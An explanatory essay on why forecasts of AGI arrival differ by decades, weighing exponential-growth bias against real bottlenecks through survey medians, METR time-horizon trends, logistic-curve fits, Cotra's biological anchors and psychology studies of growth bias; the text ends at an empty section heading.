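# Why experts disagree about AGI dates: misjudged exponential growth or real bottlenecks?

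## The disagreement and its two explanations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work as well as skilled humans. Forecasts of when it will arrive, called AI timelines, differ by decades. Some forecasters who follow the technology closely expect AGI before 2030. Others with similar training, who read the same published results, expect it around 2050 or well after.

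There are two competing explanations for the gap. The bias explanation is that people who give late dates fail to reason correctly about exponential growth, so they see a quantity double every few months and still expect it to grow slowly. The bottleneck explanation is that they understand the growth well enough but expect specific obstacles to slow it, or to keep it from carrying over to real work. The difference matters to anyone who uses these forecasts, because a late date deserves much more weight if it comes from a sound judgement about, say, the supply of training data than if it comes from a mistake about exponential growth.

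### Current forecasts

An AGI timeline is usually a probability distribution over years. People quote its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. A survey median is the middle of many people's answers.

Four sources cover most of the range. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, and its newest AGI dates appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as skilled generalists, so most are not AI specialists. AI Impacts, a research project, polls researchers who publish at the leading AI venues, most recently for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Metaculus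 is a website that pools volunteers' forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its own members' forecasts, which rely heavily on measured trends.

| Forecasters | Date of the forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
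| LEAP superforecasters | Same | Same | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | December 2024 | Unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, "full automation of labor" | December 2024 | For any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | 26 July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests that includes a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
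| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | 26 July 2026 | One system passes a harder set, which includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 |

The AI Impacts dates in the table come secondhand from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They are the oldest in the table, because AI Impacts published them in September 2026, nearly two years after it collected the answers. Kokotajlo's date combines his January median with a later revision. The median was December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's medians about a year and a half earlier. In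 August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly further.

Two of the sources also attach conditions that make their dates look earlier. The LEAP experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. That puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 80% of 50%, or 40% (medians across people do not strictly multiply), so an unconditional median would fall some years later. The AI Futures Project decided in August that its forecasts describe a world in which AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The gap between mid-2029 and 2050 is therefore not a clean measure of disagreement about one event.

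The definitions make the forecasts even harder to compare. In the AI Impacts survey, two descriptions of what sounds like the same achievement gave medians 56 years apart. This is very strange, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation is left over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, attributes the same gap in the previous round of the survey to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the glossary that AI Impacts published for an earlier round refers to machines that "could be built", which concerns only capability. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, Portfolio reports, but suggest that the definitions and the phrasing of the questions contribute.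 Neither misjudging exponential growth nor believing in bottlenecks would, by itself, move the date by half a century when only the wording changes.

Differing definitions are therefore a third source of disagreement, but they do not explain all of it. Sarma and colleagues conclude that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are held constant, and that people in the same organisations who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

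In the newest survey, researchers given the same definition of AGI disagreed even about whether it already exists. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is too small to conclude much about the field as a whole.

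### Exponential growth in one example

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period. Its doubling time, T, is then constant, so if it starts at N₀, it reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski offers the "rule of 72" for converting a growth rate into a doubling time: something that grows by x% a week doubles in about 72/x weeks.

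In an example from the magazine Inference, two series start at 1. One adds ten at every step and the other doubles. After five steps the adding series is ahead, at 51 against 32. After ten steps it has reached 101, and the doubling series 1,024. Someone who judged by size alone at step five would have wrongly expected the adding series to stay ahead.

On an ordinary chart, the doubling series stays near the bottom and then shoots upward. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios, so the rise from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the rise from 512 to 1,024, and the series becomes a straight line. When AI forecasters talk of extending a straight line, they nearly always mean a line on this kind of chart, where each further inch multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

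A third series also starts at 1 and doubles at first, but it has a ceiling of 1,000. It follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that looks exponential early on and flattens as it nears its limit. After five steps it is at 31, while the uncapped series is at 32. After ten steps it is at 506, about half the uncapped value. After fifteen it has reached 970 and almost stopped growing, while the uncapped series has passed 32,000. With even a little noise in the measurements, nobody could have told the two series apart at step five.

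### The bias explanation

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who previously worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, made the case for bias in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. The "again" refers to Covid-19. In early 2020, he recalls, anyone who extended the case counts could see a pandemic coming, but politicians, journalists and commentators kept treating it as a remote or local problem for weeks. He sees the same thing happening with AI. People notice that a model still makes mistakes when it writes a program and conclude that models will never do the job properly, though a few years earlier a model writing programs at all would have been science fiction. Or they chat with two successive models, notice little difference, and decide that progress has stalled.

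He contrasts these impressions with two measurements. The first is the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It had been doubling about every seven months. The second is OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models) with tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and by September 2025 the best models had come close to the experts.

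He argues that the improvement has been regular for years and shows up in software and many other industries, so it would be very surprising if it stopped now. He says even a cautious extension of the trends would have models working alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, matching experts in many industries by the end of that year, and often outperforming them by the end of 2027. On METR's tasks, models passed the eight-hour mark early at 50% success but had not reached it at 80% by May 2026. He adds that forecasters will probably do better by extending straight lines on graphs than by listening to most experts.

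The argument that people misjudge exponential growth is strong against those it mostly describes, who judge a trend by their last conversation with a chatbot. It is harder to apply to AI researchers who say 2050, many of whom routinely plot their results on logarithmic axes. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the frontier laboratories. Both groups presumably know what a doubling time is. Their intuitions may still be wrong, but a bias they share would not by itself explain why they disagree. Access to unreleased models is a reason to trust the laboratory staff, though many of them also have money and reputations that depend on fast progress.

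The Covid comparison also illustrates a limit of extrapolation that Schrittwieser does not discuss. A count of 100,000 cases that doubles every three days passes the world's population in about seven weeks. People who ignored the curve in February 2020 were badly wrong about March, but anyone who had extended it to the summer would also have been wrong, because an epidemic runs out of people to infect and people change their behaviour. Extrapolation was the right method over a few weeks but useless over six months. The comparison doesn't help us determine whether AGI would come before or after exponential progress in AI slows.

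### The bottleneck explanation

A sceptic can accept every data point that Schrittwieser relies on and still expect the curve to bend. This is the strongest general form of the bottleneck explanation. The series with the ceiling shows why it is coherent, since the early data fit continued exponential growth and an eventual slowdown almost equally well. Because this sceptic already accepts that the line has been straight so far, pointing to it again does not answer the objection.

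AI progress has depended on exponential growth in inputs such as computing power, data and money. Any of these could run short, which would slow progress. Sarma and colleagues mostly assume in their own analysis that investment and improvement will continue, but they list a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the possible causes of another "AI winter", a lull like those the field has been through before. Research itself can also be slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions two reasons: researchers' goals are often unclear, and a change to an algorithm may need a long trial before anyone can tell whether it improved the model. If that trial involves waiting for a training run to finish, an AI that writes code ten times faster does not shorten it by much.

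Bottlenecks could also delay AGI without slowing the measured trend. Benchmark scores may keep rising while what they measure diverges from what people care about, because benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs or because skill at them does not generalise. A forecaster who believes this could predict next year's scores perfectly and still give a date of 2050 for AGI. Past forecasts offer a hint of this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting the year's progress.

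The weakness of the bottleneck explanation is that it is easy to assert. Every exponential trend in a finite world ends eventually, so predicting that something will stop this one doesn't help to date AGI. To support 2050 over 2030, a sceptic has to name the obstacle, estimate roughly when it will slow progress, and explain why the usual responses (more money, a substitute input, a different method) won't overcome it. The obstacle also has to take effect before AGI would otherwise arrive, or it doesn't change the forecast.

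### Why both can be partly true

Both explanations can be true. The same person can underestimate how fast a measured trend will run and still be right that the trend leaves something out. The LEAP answers may reflect some of both. The median expert expects models to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and AGI only about twenty years after that. If models reach the first milestone sooner than forecast, that would be a sign of bias. But most of the delay comes after that milestone, so the experts must think AGI requires something more than the ability to complete longer software tasks.

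Forecasters with early dates don't ignore obstacles either. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Eli Lifland sets his dates later than the group's model does, partly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and partly because data may be scarcer than it assumes. The model gives a 70% chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than its AI, but his colleague Brendan Halstead lowers this to 60%. Believing in an obstacle also doesn't guarantee a late date. Playtech reports that of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66% thought it already exists or will within five years. At least 19 people must have held both views, and some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

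Even if the bias explanation is completely right about a forecaster, her date isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose she said 2050 because she misjudges exponential growth. Chips might run short in 2031 for reasons she never considered, and her date might turn out close by luck. A colleague who calculates the growth correctly might overlook a real limit and miss by decades. Showing that a forecast came from a bias removes one reason for believing it, but judging the date itself still takes evidence about AI.

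## What a growth trend implies about a date

Forecasters who predict early dates often get them by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. To get a date from the doubling time, a forecaster also has to decide how long a task a model must be able to complete to count as AGI, and whether the trend will hold until then.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, first times hired professionals on self-contained tasks that a program can score. The professionals work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have about five years' experience on average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the suite METR used for its chart up to May 2026, with about four human attempts at a typical task. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.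 For the 29% of tasks without a valid timing, it used an expert's estimate.

An AI model then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks its results. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, α measures how capable the model is, and β measures how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). (This curve describes one model across tasks of different lengths. The logistic curve discussed further on describes progress over time, which is a separate matter.)

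Horizons at other success rates come from the same curve. If β were 0.7, the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be roughly a hundredth of it. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the model doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so METR compares a two-hour task to what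 a new hire or a freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

### The series and its rival doubling times

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded values for the main models on METR's chart:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
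| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

People quote several doubling times for this series, mostly because they fit lines to different stretches of it. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. A few months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the 2024 pace at possibly one doubling every four months. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite, called Time Horizon 1.1, and still got a doubling time of about seven months (196 days) over the full series, but only 89 days for models since 2024.

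The estimated doubling time depends a lot on the period chosen. By Lee's rounded values, the horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1 and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a newer measurement by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new suite that adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models do worse on tasks that need judgement. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives the main figures, citing The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about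 a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand, but they are well within the range of the earlier estimates.

### Why METR distrusted values above 16 hours

To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, Lee reports, so METR could say that the model was better than its predecessors but not how much better. The confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

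Choices about the analysis also began to matter more. In a March research note, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

Someone who extrapolates the trend from the wrong end of this interval will be off by only a year or two on the date. Going from 5 hours to 66 hours takes 3.7 doublings, which is about 15 months at four months per doubling and 26 months at seven.

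More worryingly, a doubling in task length may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 models and let the difficulty of a task vary more freely with its length. They found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly regularly with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all twelve measures they tried.

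Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. But the longest tasks in the suite they studied take about 30 hours, and they see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to continue the pattern. Tasks in some longer range could be unusually easy or unusually hard for AI. Extending the trend to year-long tasks assumes that it holds at lengths the suite did not cover.

### From a doubling time to a date

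With those cautions, the calculation is simple:

years to AGI = log₂(required horizon / current horizon) × doubling time + delay from any slowdown + delay between benchmark success and real work

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Experts can disagree about four things in this formula: how fast the horizon doubles, how long that rate will last, what level is required, and how well performance on benchmark tasks carries over to real work.

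Suppose the current horizon is 16 hours in May 2026, the top of the range METR trusted at the time. Suppose also that AGI requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The ratio is 125, which is almost exactly seven doublings. With no slowdown and perfect transfer, the doubling time gives the date directly:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
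| 89 days | 17-fold | 20 months | January 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 25 months | June 2028 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 28 months | September 2028 |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 49 months | June 2030 |
| 41 months | 1.2-fold | 284 months | January 2050 |

For comparison, the last row shows the doubling time the trend would need to arrive in 2050. At 41 months, it is almost six times the longest anyone has measured. Whether the horizon doubles every three months or every seven changes the arrival date by two and a half years, so disagreement over past rates cannot by itself produce a date of 2050.

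Starting from the newer figures hardly changes this. From 40 hours in November 2026, 5.6 doublings remain, and at 3.6 months each, they lead to July 2028.

One working year is an arbitrary requirement, and a sceptic could reasonably ask for more, but each doubling of the requirement adds only one doubling time to the date. If AGI needed a horizon of a hundred working years, the date would be late 2030 at the four-month rate and spring 2034 at the seven-month rate. Delaying it to 2050 at the seven-month rate would take a requirement of more than ten billion working years, which is more than all the world's workers complete in a year. Requiring higher reliability has a similarly small effect. On the illustrative curve above, going from 50% success to 99% takes between six and seven doublings, or about two years at the four-month rate.

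That leaves persistence and transfer. A forecaster who accepts the measured trend and still says 2050 must believe that the trend will slow drastically, or that a model could have a year-long horizon on METR's tasks and still be far from AGI. (A third possibility is that she hasn't done the calculation.)

A mild slowdown isn't enough to produce a late date. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 25% longer than the last, models would still reach 2,000 hours in about five years, in 2031. To delay them until 2050, each doubling would have to take nearly 80% longer than the last, so that the seventh took about ten years. A slowdown like that would show up in the measurements well before the end of the decade. The other way to get a late date is for the trend to hit a ceiling below the required level and stay there until someone finds a new method.

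People who predict early AGI dates also expect some slowing. A forum post called *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and gives a median of three years to AGI. But it predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November also amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

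The delay in the formula can also be negative, if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so a forecaster who allows only for positive delays is leaving out a possibility. A METR study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of a broad capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A faster-rising index is also not the same as a shorter doubling time.

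Transfer is the hardest of the four to quantify. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, which are far shorter than a working week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such figures and METR's trend is growing.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The earlier example of a series with a ceiling showed that it looks exponential at first. The formulas show for how long. For a horizon that starts at E₀ and doubles every T months, the exponential is

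E(t) = E₀ × 2^(t/T)

A logistic curve with a ceiling K that starts out the same way is

L(t) = K / (1 + (K/E₀) × 2^(−t/T))

which equals E(t) / (1 + E(t)/K). While E is tiny compared with K, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves coincide. The inflection, where the logistic curve stops steepening and begins to level off, comes at half the ceiling.

Take a four-month doubling time, an exponential that starts at 16 hours, and a ceiling of 1,024 hours, about half a working year:

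| Months from start | Exponential (hours) | Logistic (hours) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 15.8 | 2% |
| 8 | 64 | 60 | 6% |
| 16 | 256 | 205 | 20% |
| 20 | 512 | 341 | 33% |
| 24 (inflection) | 1,024 | 512 | 50% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 819 | 80% |

Eight months before the inflection, the logistic curve is 20% below the exponential. METR made a correction of the same size in March when it fixed a single modelling mistake, and the gap is tiny compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the inflection, two years after the start, the curves differ by a factor of two. Eight months later, they differ by a factor of five, and the logistic curve never reaches 2,000 hours.

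The curve's shortfall below the exponential always equals the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. If models now have a horizon of 40 hours and will level off permanently at 200, the data should now be about 20% below the exponential. A sceptic who believes in that ceiling of 200 hours, or five weeks of work, can't point to any sign of it in METR's chart, but this is only weak evidence against her view.

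METR's tracker gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to the trend. The first is that a logistic fits poorly because nothing in the data suggests that growth is slowing. The second is that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. The second reason is much better, since growth towards a high enough ceiling would show no slowing yet. Jonas Moss similarly claims, in the title of a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories.

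### A flattening curve fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models by release date, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They found that growth had already begun to slow, with an inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

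That comparison depends on how one measures error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. On that scale, a 20% error on a two-hour horizon is 24 minutes, while GPT-4's whole horizon is four minutes, so the older models barely affect the fit. In effect, the S-curve uses three adjustable parameters to fit a handful of recent models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in such different ways is unfair, and that they tested all the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

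The simple S-curve also implies a ceiling. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, so the ceiling should be about twice the horizon of models in mid-2025. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, according to Kwa and colleagues, and GPT-5, from August, had one of about 137 minutes. That puts the ceiling at roughly four hours, which a new model exceeded in the same month the paper came out. METR estimated that model, Claude Opus 4.6, to have a horizon of 12 hours, and even the bottom of the very wide interval was 5 hours.

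Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two technologies: the base language model, and the training that teaches it to reason in steps before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1. Each follows its own S-curve. They estimate that the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would pass its own in June 2026. In this model, growth looked exponential because progress in the new technology sped up as progress in the old one slowed.

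They back this up with a theorem about products of S-curves whose inflections come one after another. Before the first inflection, the product grows exponentially. Each time another component flattens, the growth rate drops, and after the last inflection the product levels off. With a fixed set of components, the doubling time should therefore lengthen. METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024, which is consistent with the theorem only if reasoning arrived as a new component, as Ge and colleagues propose.

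Ge and colleagues' two-part model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about July 2026, after which the two-part model levels off. It is early to judge, but the first evidence is against the two-part model. Extending GPT-5's 137-minute horizon at the old seven-month doubling time gives about ten hours for November 2026. The reported figure for that month was a working week, about four times as long. Horizons therefore grew faster than the exponential that Ge and colleagues thought too optimistic.

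They claimed only that a plateau was a plausible alternative, not that they had shown progress was ending, and they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible too. The failure of their curves rules out a ceiling of a few hours, but not one of a few hundred hours. They are also still right that if a string of separate inventions has kept the line straight, extending it means betting that more inventions will arrive on time. Researchers may well be able to judge whether that will happen, but they would have to rely on what they know about AI rather than on the curve.

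### Compound growth with a late answer: biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that explicitly compounded growth and still arrived at a median date of about 2050. She asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the training would take from comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors". The lowest was roughly the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. The highest was the computation that all nervous systems have performed over the history of evolution.

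Cotra then projected three trends: hardware gets cheaper, budgets grow, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. The calculation has the same structure as the time-horizon formula. One divides the required computation by the amount affordable today, counts the doublings in that ratio, and multiplies by the doubling time. Cotra did not overlook exponential growth, since her model consists almost entirely of it.

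Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, which later proved too slow. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for language models had been halving about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the requirement falls fourfold if it halves every two and a half years, and about 180-fold if it halves every eight months. Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040 in 2022, partly for a different reason: she had come to think that a less capable system would be enough if it could automate AI research.

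A wrong growth rate shifted the date far more here than it could in the time-horizon example. Some of Cotra's anchors were ten or more orders of magnitude beyond the largest training runs of 2020. That is over thirty doublings, so a small mistake about the length of each one adds up to decades. The time-horizon example has only seven doublings to go, so the same kind of mistake shifts the date by a few years at most. Cotra's late date came from a growth rate that was too low. Neither explanation fits that very well, because she hadn't misunderstood compounding or identified an obstacle that would stop the trend.

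## Experiments on how people extrapolate growth

The bias explanation is about people who judge growth by intuition, whereas Cotra used a model to calculate it. Psychologists have tested such intuitive judgments since the 1970s. Their main finding is exponential growth bias, a tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. They have also found trend damping, a tendency to forecast less change than a straight continuation of the trend would give. Both biases are well established, but it is much less clear that either is large enough to move an AGI forecast from 2030 to 2050.

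### Asking for a number and asking for a date

For *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) surveyed 459 students at Swiss universities during the country's first Covid-19 lockdown, in March 2020. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The students were given a problem about an imaginary epidemic in a country with 974 cases. In the fast version, cases grow by 26% a day, doubling every three days, and reach about a million after 30 days. In the slow version, they grow by 9% a day, doubling about every eight days, and reach about 13,000.

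Each student saw the growth either as a daily rate or as a doubling time. Half the groups estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days, and the others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. Schonger and Sele asked everyone to rely on intuition and not use calculators. A student who underestimates the growth will guess too few cases or too many days.

| Growth shown as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share underestimating growth |
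|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days to 1 million | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days to 1 million | 30 | 30 | 21% |
| 9% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | Cases after 30 days | About 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |
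| 9% a day | Days to 1 million | 80 | 90 | 54% |
| Doubling every 8 days | Days to 1 million | 80 | 80 | 28% |

In the fast version, when students saw a daily rate and estimated the number of cases, their median estimate was too low by a factor of more than sixty. When they saw the doubling time instead, the median rose to about a quarter of the right answer. When the question asked for a length of time, the median was exactly right with either wording. Some of that could be luck, since "about a month" is an easy guess, but the medians were also close in the slow version, where the answer was 80 days.

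The difference isn't only because errors look smaller in days than in cases. If cases grew from 974 to only 15,000 in 30 days, they would take about 76 days to reach a million. Students with the same mistaken growth rate in mind should therefore have answered about 76 days, but their median answer was 30.

AGI surveys usually ask for a date, and this bias was weaker in questions of that kind. This counts against the bias explanation, but not decisively. The students had a starting number, a growth rate and a target, while an AI researcher filling in a survey has to supply all three. She might also choose her date by imagining what AI will be able to do in 2030, then in 2035 and so on, and stopping at the first year when it seems capable enough. She would then be answering a series of questions about quantities, and the bias could be as strong as it was in the students' answers to such questions.

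### How much bias it takes to reach 2050

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, described the bias as a tendency to treat exponential functions as if they were closer to linear, and found that more biased households borrow more and save less. Königsheim, Lukas and Nöth (2017), in *Individual Preferences and the Exponential Growth Bias*, write Stango and Zinman's model of the bias as

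perceived value = starting value × (1 + i)^((1 − θ)t)

Here, i is the growth rate per period, t is the number of periods, and θ is the strength of the bias. At θ = 0 a person sees the growth correctly, and at θ = 1 she sees no growth. At θ = 0.5 she expects ten years to produce the growth that five years actually would.

The same mistake lengthens a waiting time. If a quantity has to grow by a factor of R, the true wait t satisfies (1 + i)^t = R. The biased forecaster expects a wait t′ that satisfies (1 + i)^((1 − θ)t′) = R, so

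t′ = t / (1 − θ)

In the earlier example, models needed seven doublings from May 2026 to reach a time horizon of one working year, which would take 49 months at seven months per doubling. Suppose a forecaster accepts the trend and the target and expects no obstacles. To predict January 2050, which is 284 months after May 2026, she would need a θ of about 0.83. At four months per doubling, she would need a θ of about 0.90.

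| θ | Date at a 4-month doubling time | Date at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 0.20 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 0.61 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 0.83 | About 2040 | 2050 |
| 0.90 | About 2050 | About 2067 |

Typical measured values of θ are much lower than 0.83. Königsheim and colleagues give Stango and Zinman's median estimate as 0.2, which delays the predicted date by about a year at most. In the fast version of the epidemic problem, the students' median answers imply a θ of about 0.61 when they saw growth rates and estimated cases, 0.20 when they saw doubling times and estimated cases, and zero when they estimated days. Even a θ of 0.61 delays the predicted date only to 2036.

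These values of θ also change when the question is reworded, which is a problem for the model if θ is meant to be a fixed property of a person's mind. The estimates depend on the method of measurement too. Königsheim and colleagues inferred the bias from people's choices between earlier and later payments, and their estimate fell by half once they accounted for an extra franc or euro being worth less to someone who already has more of them.

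Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, have another objection. Stango and Zinman's formula implies that a biased person gets the answer wrong even after one period, when there has been nothing to compound. But three-quarters of Levy and Tasoff's sample got such questions exactly right. They propose a model in which a person compounds part of the growth and simply adds up the rest. With a constant growth rate, it becomes

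perceived growth after n periods = (1 + a × i)^n + (1 − a) × i × n

Here a measures accuracy, so it runs in the opposite direction to θ. Someone with an a of 1 estimates exponential growth correctly, and someone with an a of 0 treats it as linear.

Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans questions about investments, paid them for accuracy and let them use any tools they liked. The median accuracy was 0.6, 96% scored below 1, and about a third scored zero.

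That last group gives the bias explanation its best support. Treat each doubling as one period. A forecaster with the median accuracy of 0.6 expects to wait about ten periods instead of seven, so at the seven-month rate she expects a year-long horizon in 2032. A forecaster who scores zero thinks that models gain 16 hours every seven months, and she won't expect 2,000 hours until 2098. Even at the four-month rate she would say 2067. (Dividing time into shorter periods makes her dates later still.)

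The bias could therefore lead a sizeable minority of people to give extremely late dates. But it could produce a median of 2050 by itself only if it affected experts more than it affects the public. At the seven-month rate, at least half of the experts would need to have an accuracy of about 0.12 or less.

### Education, calculators and warnings

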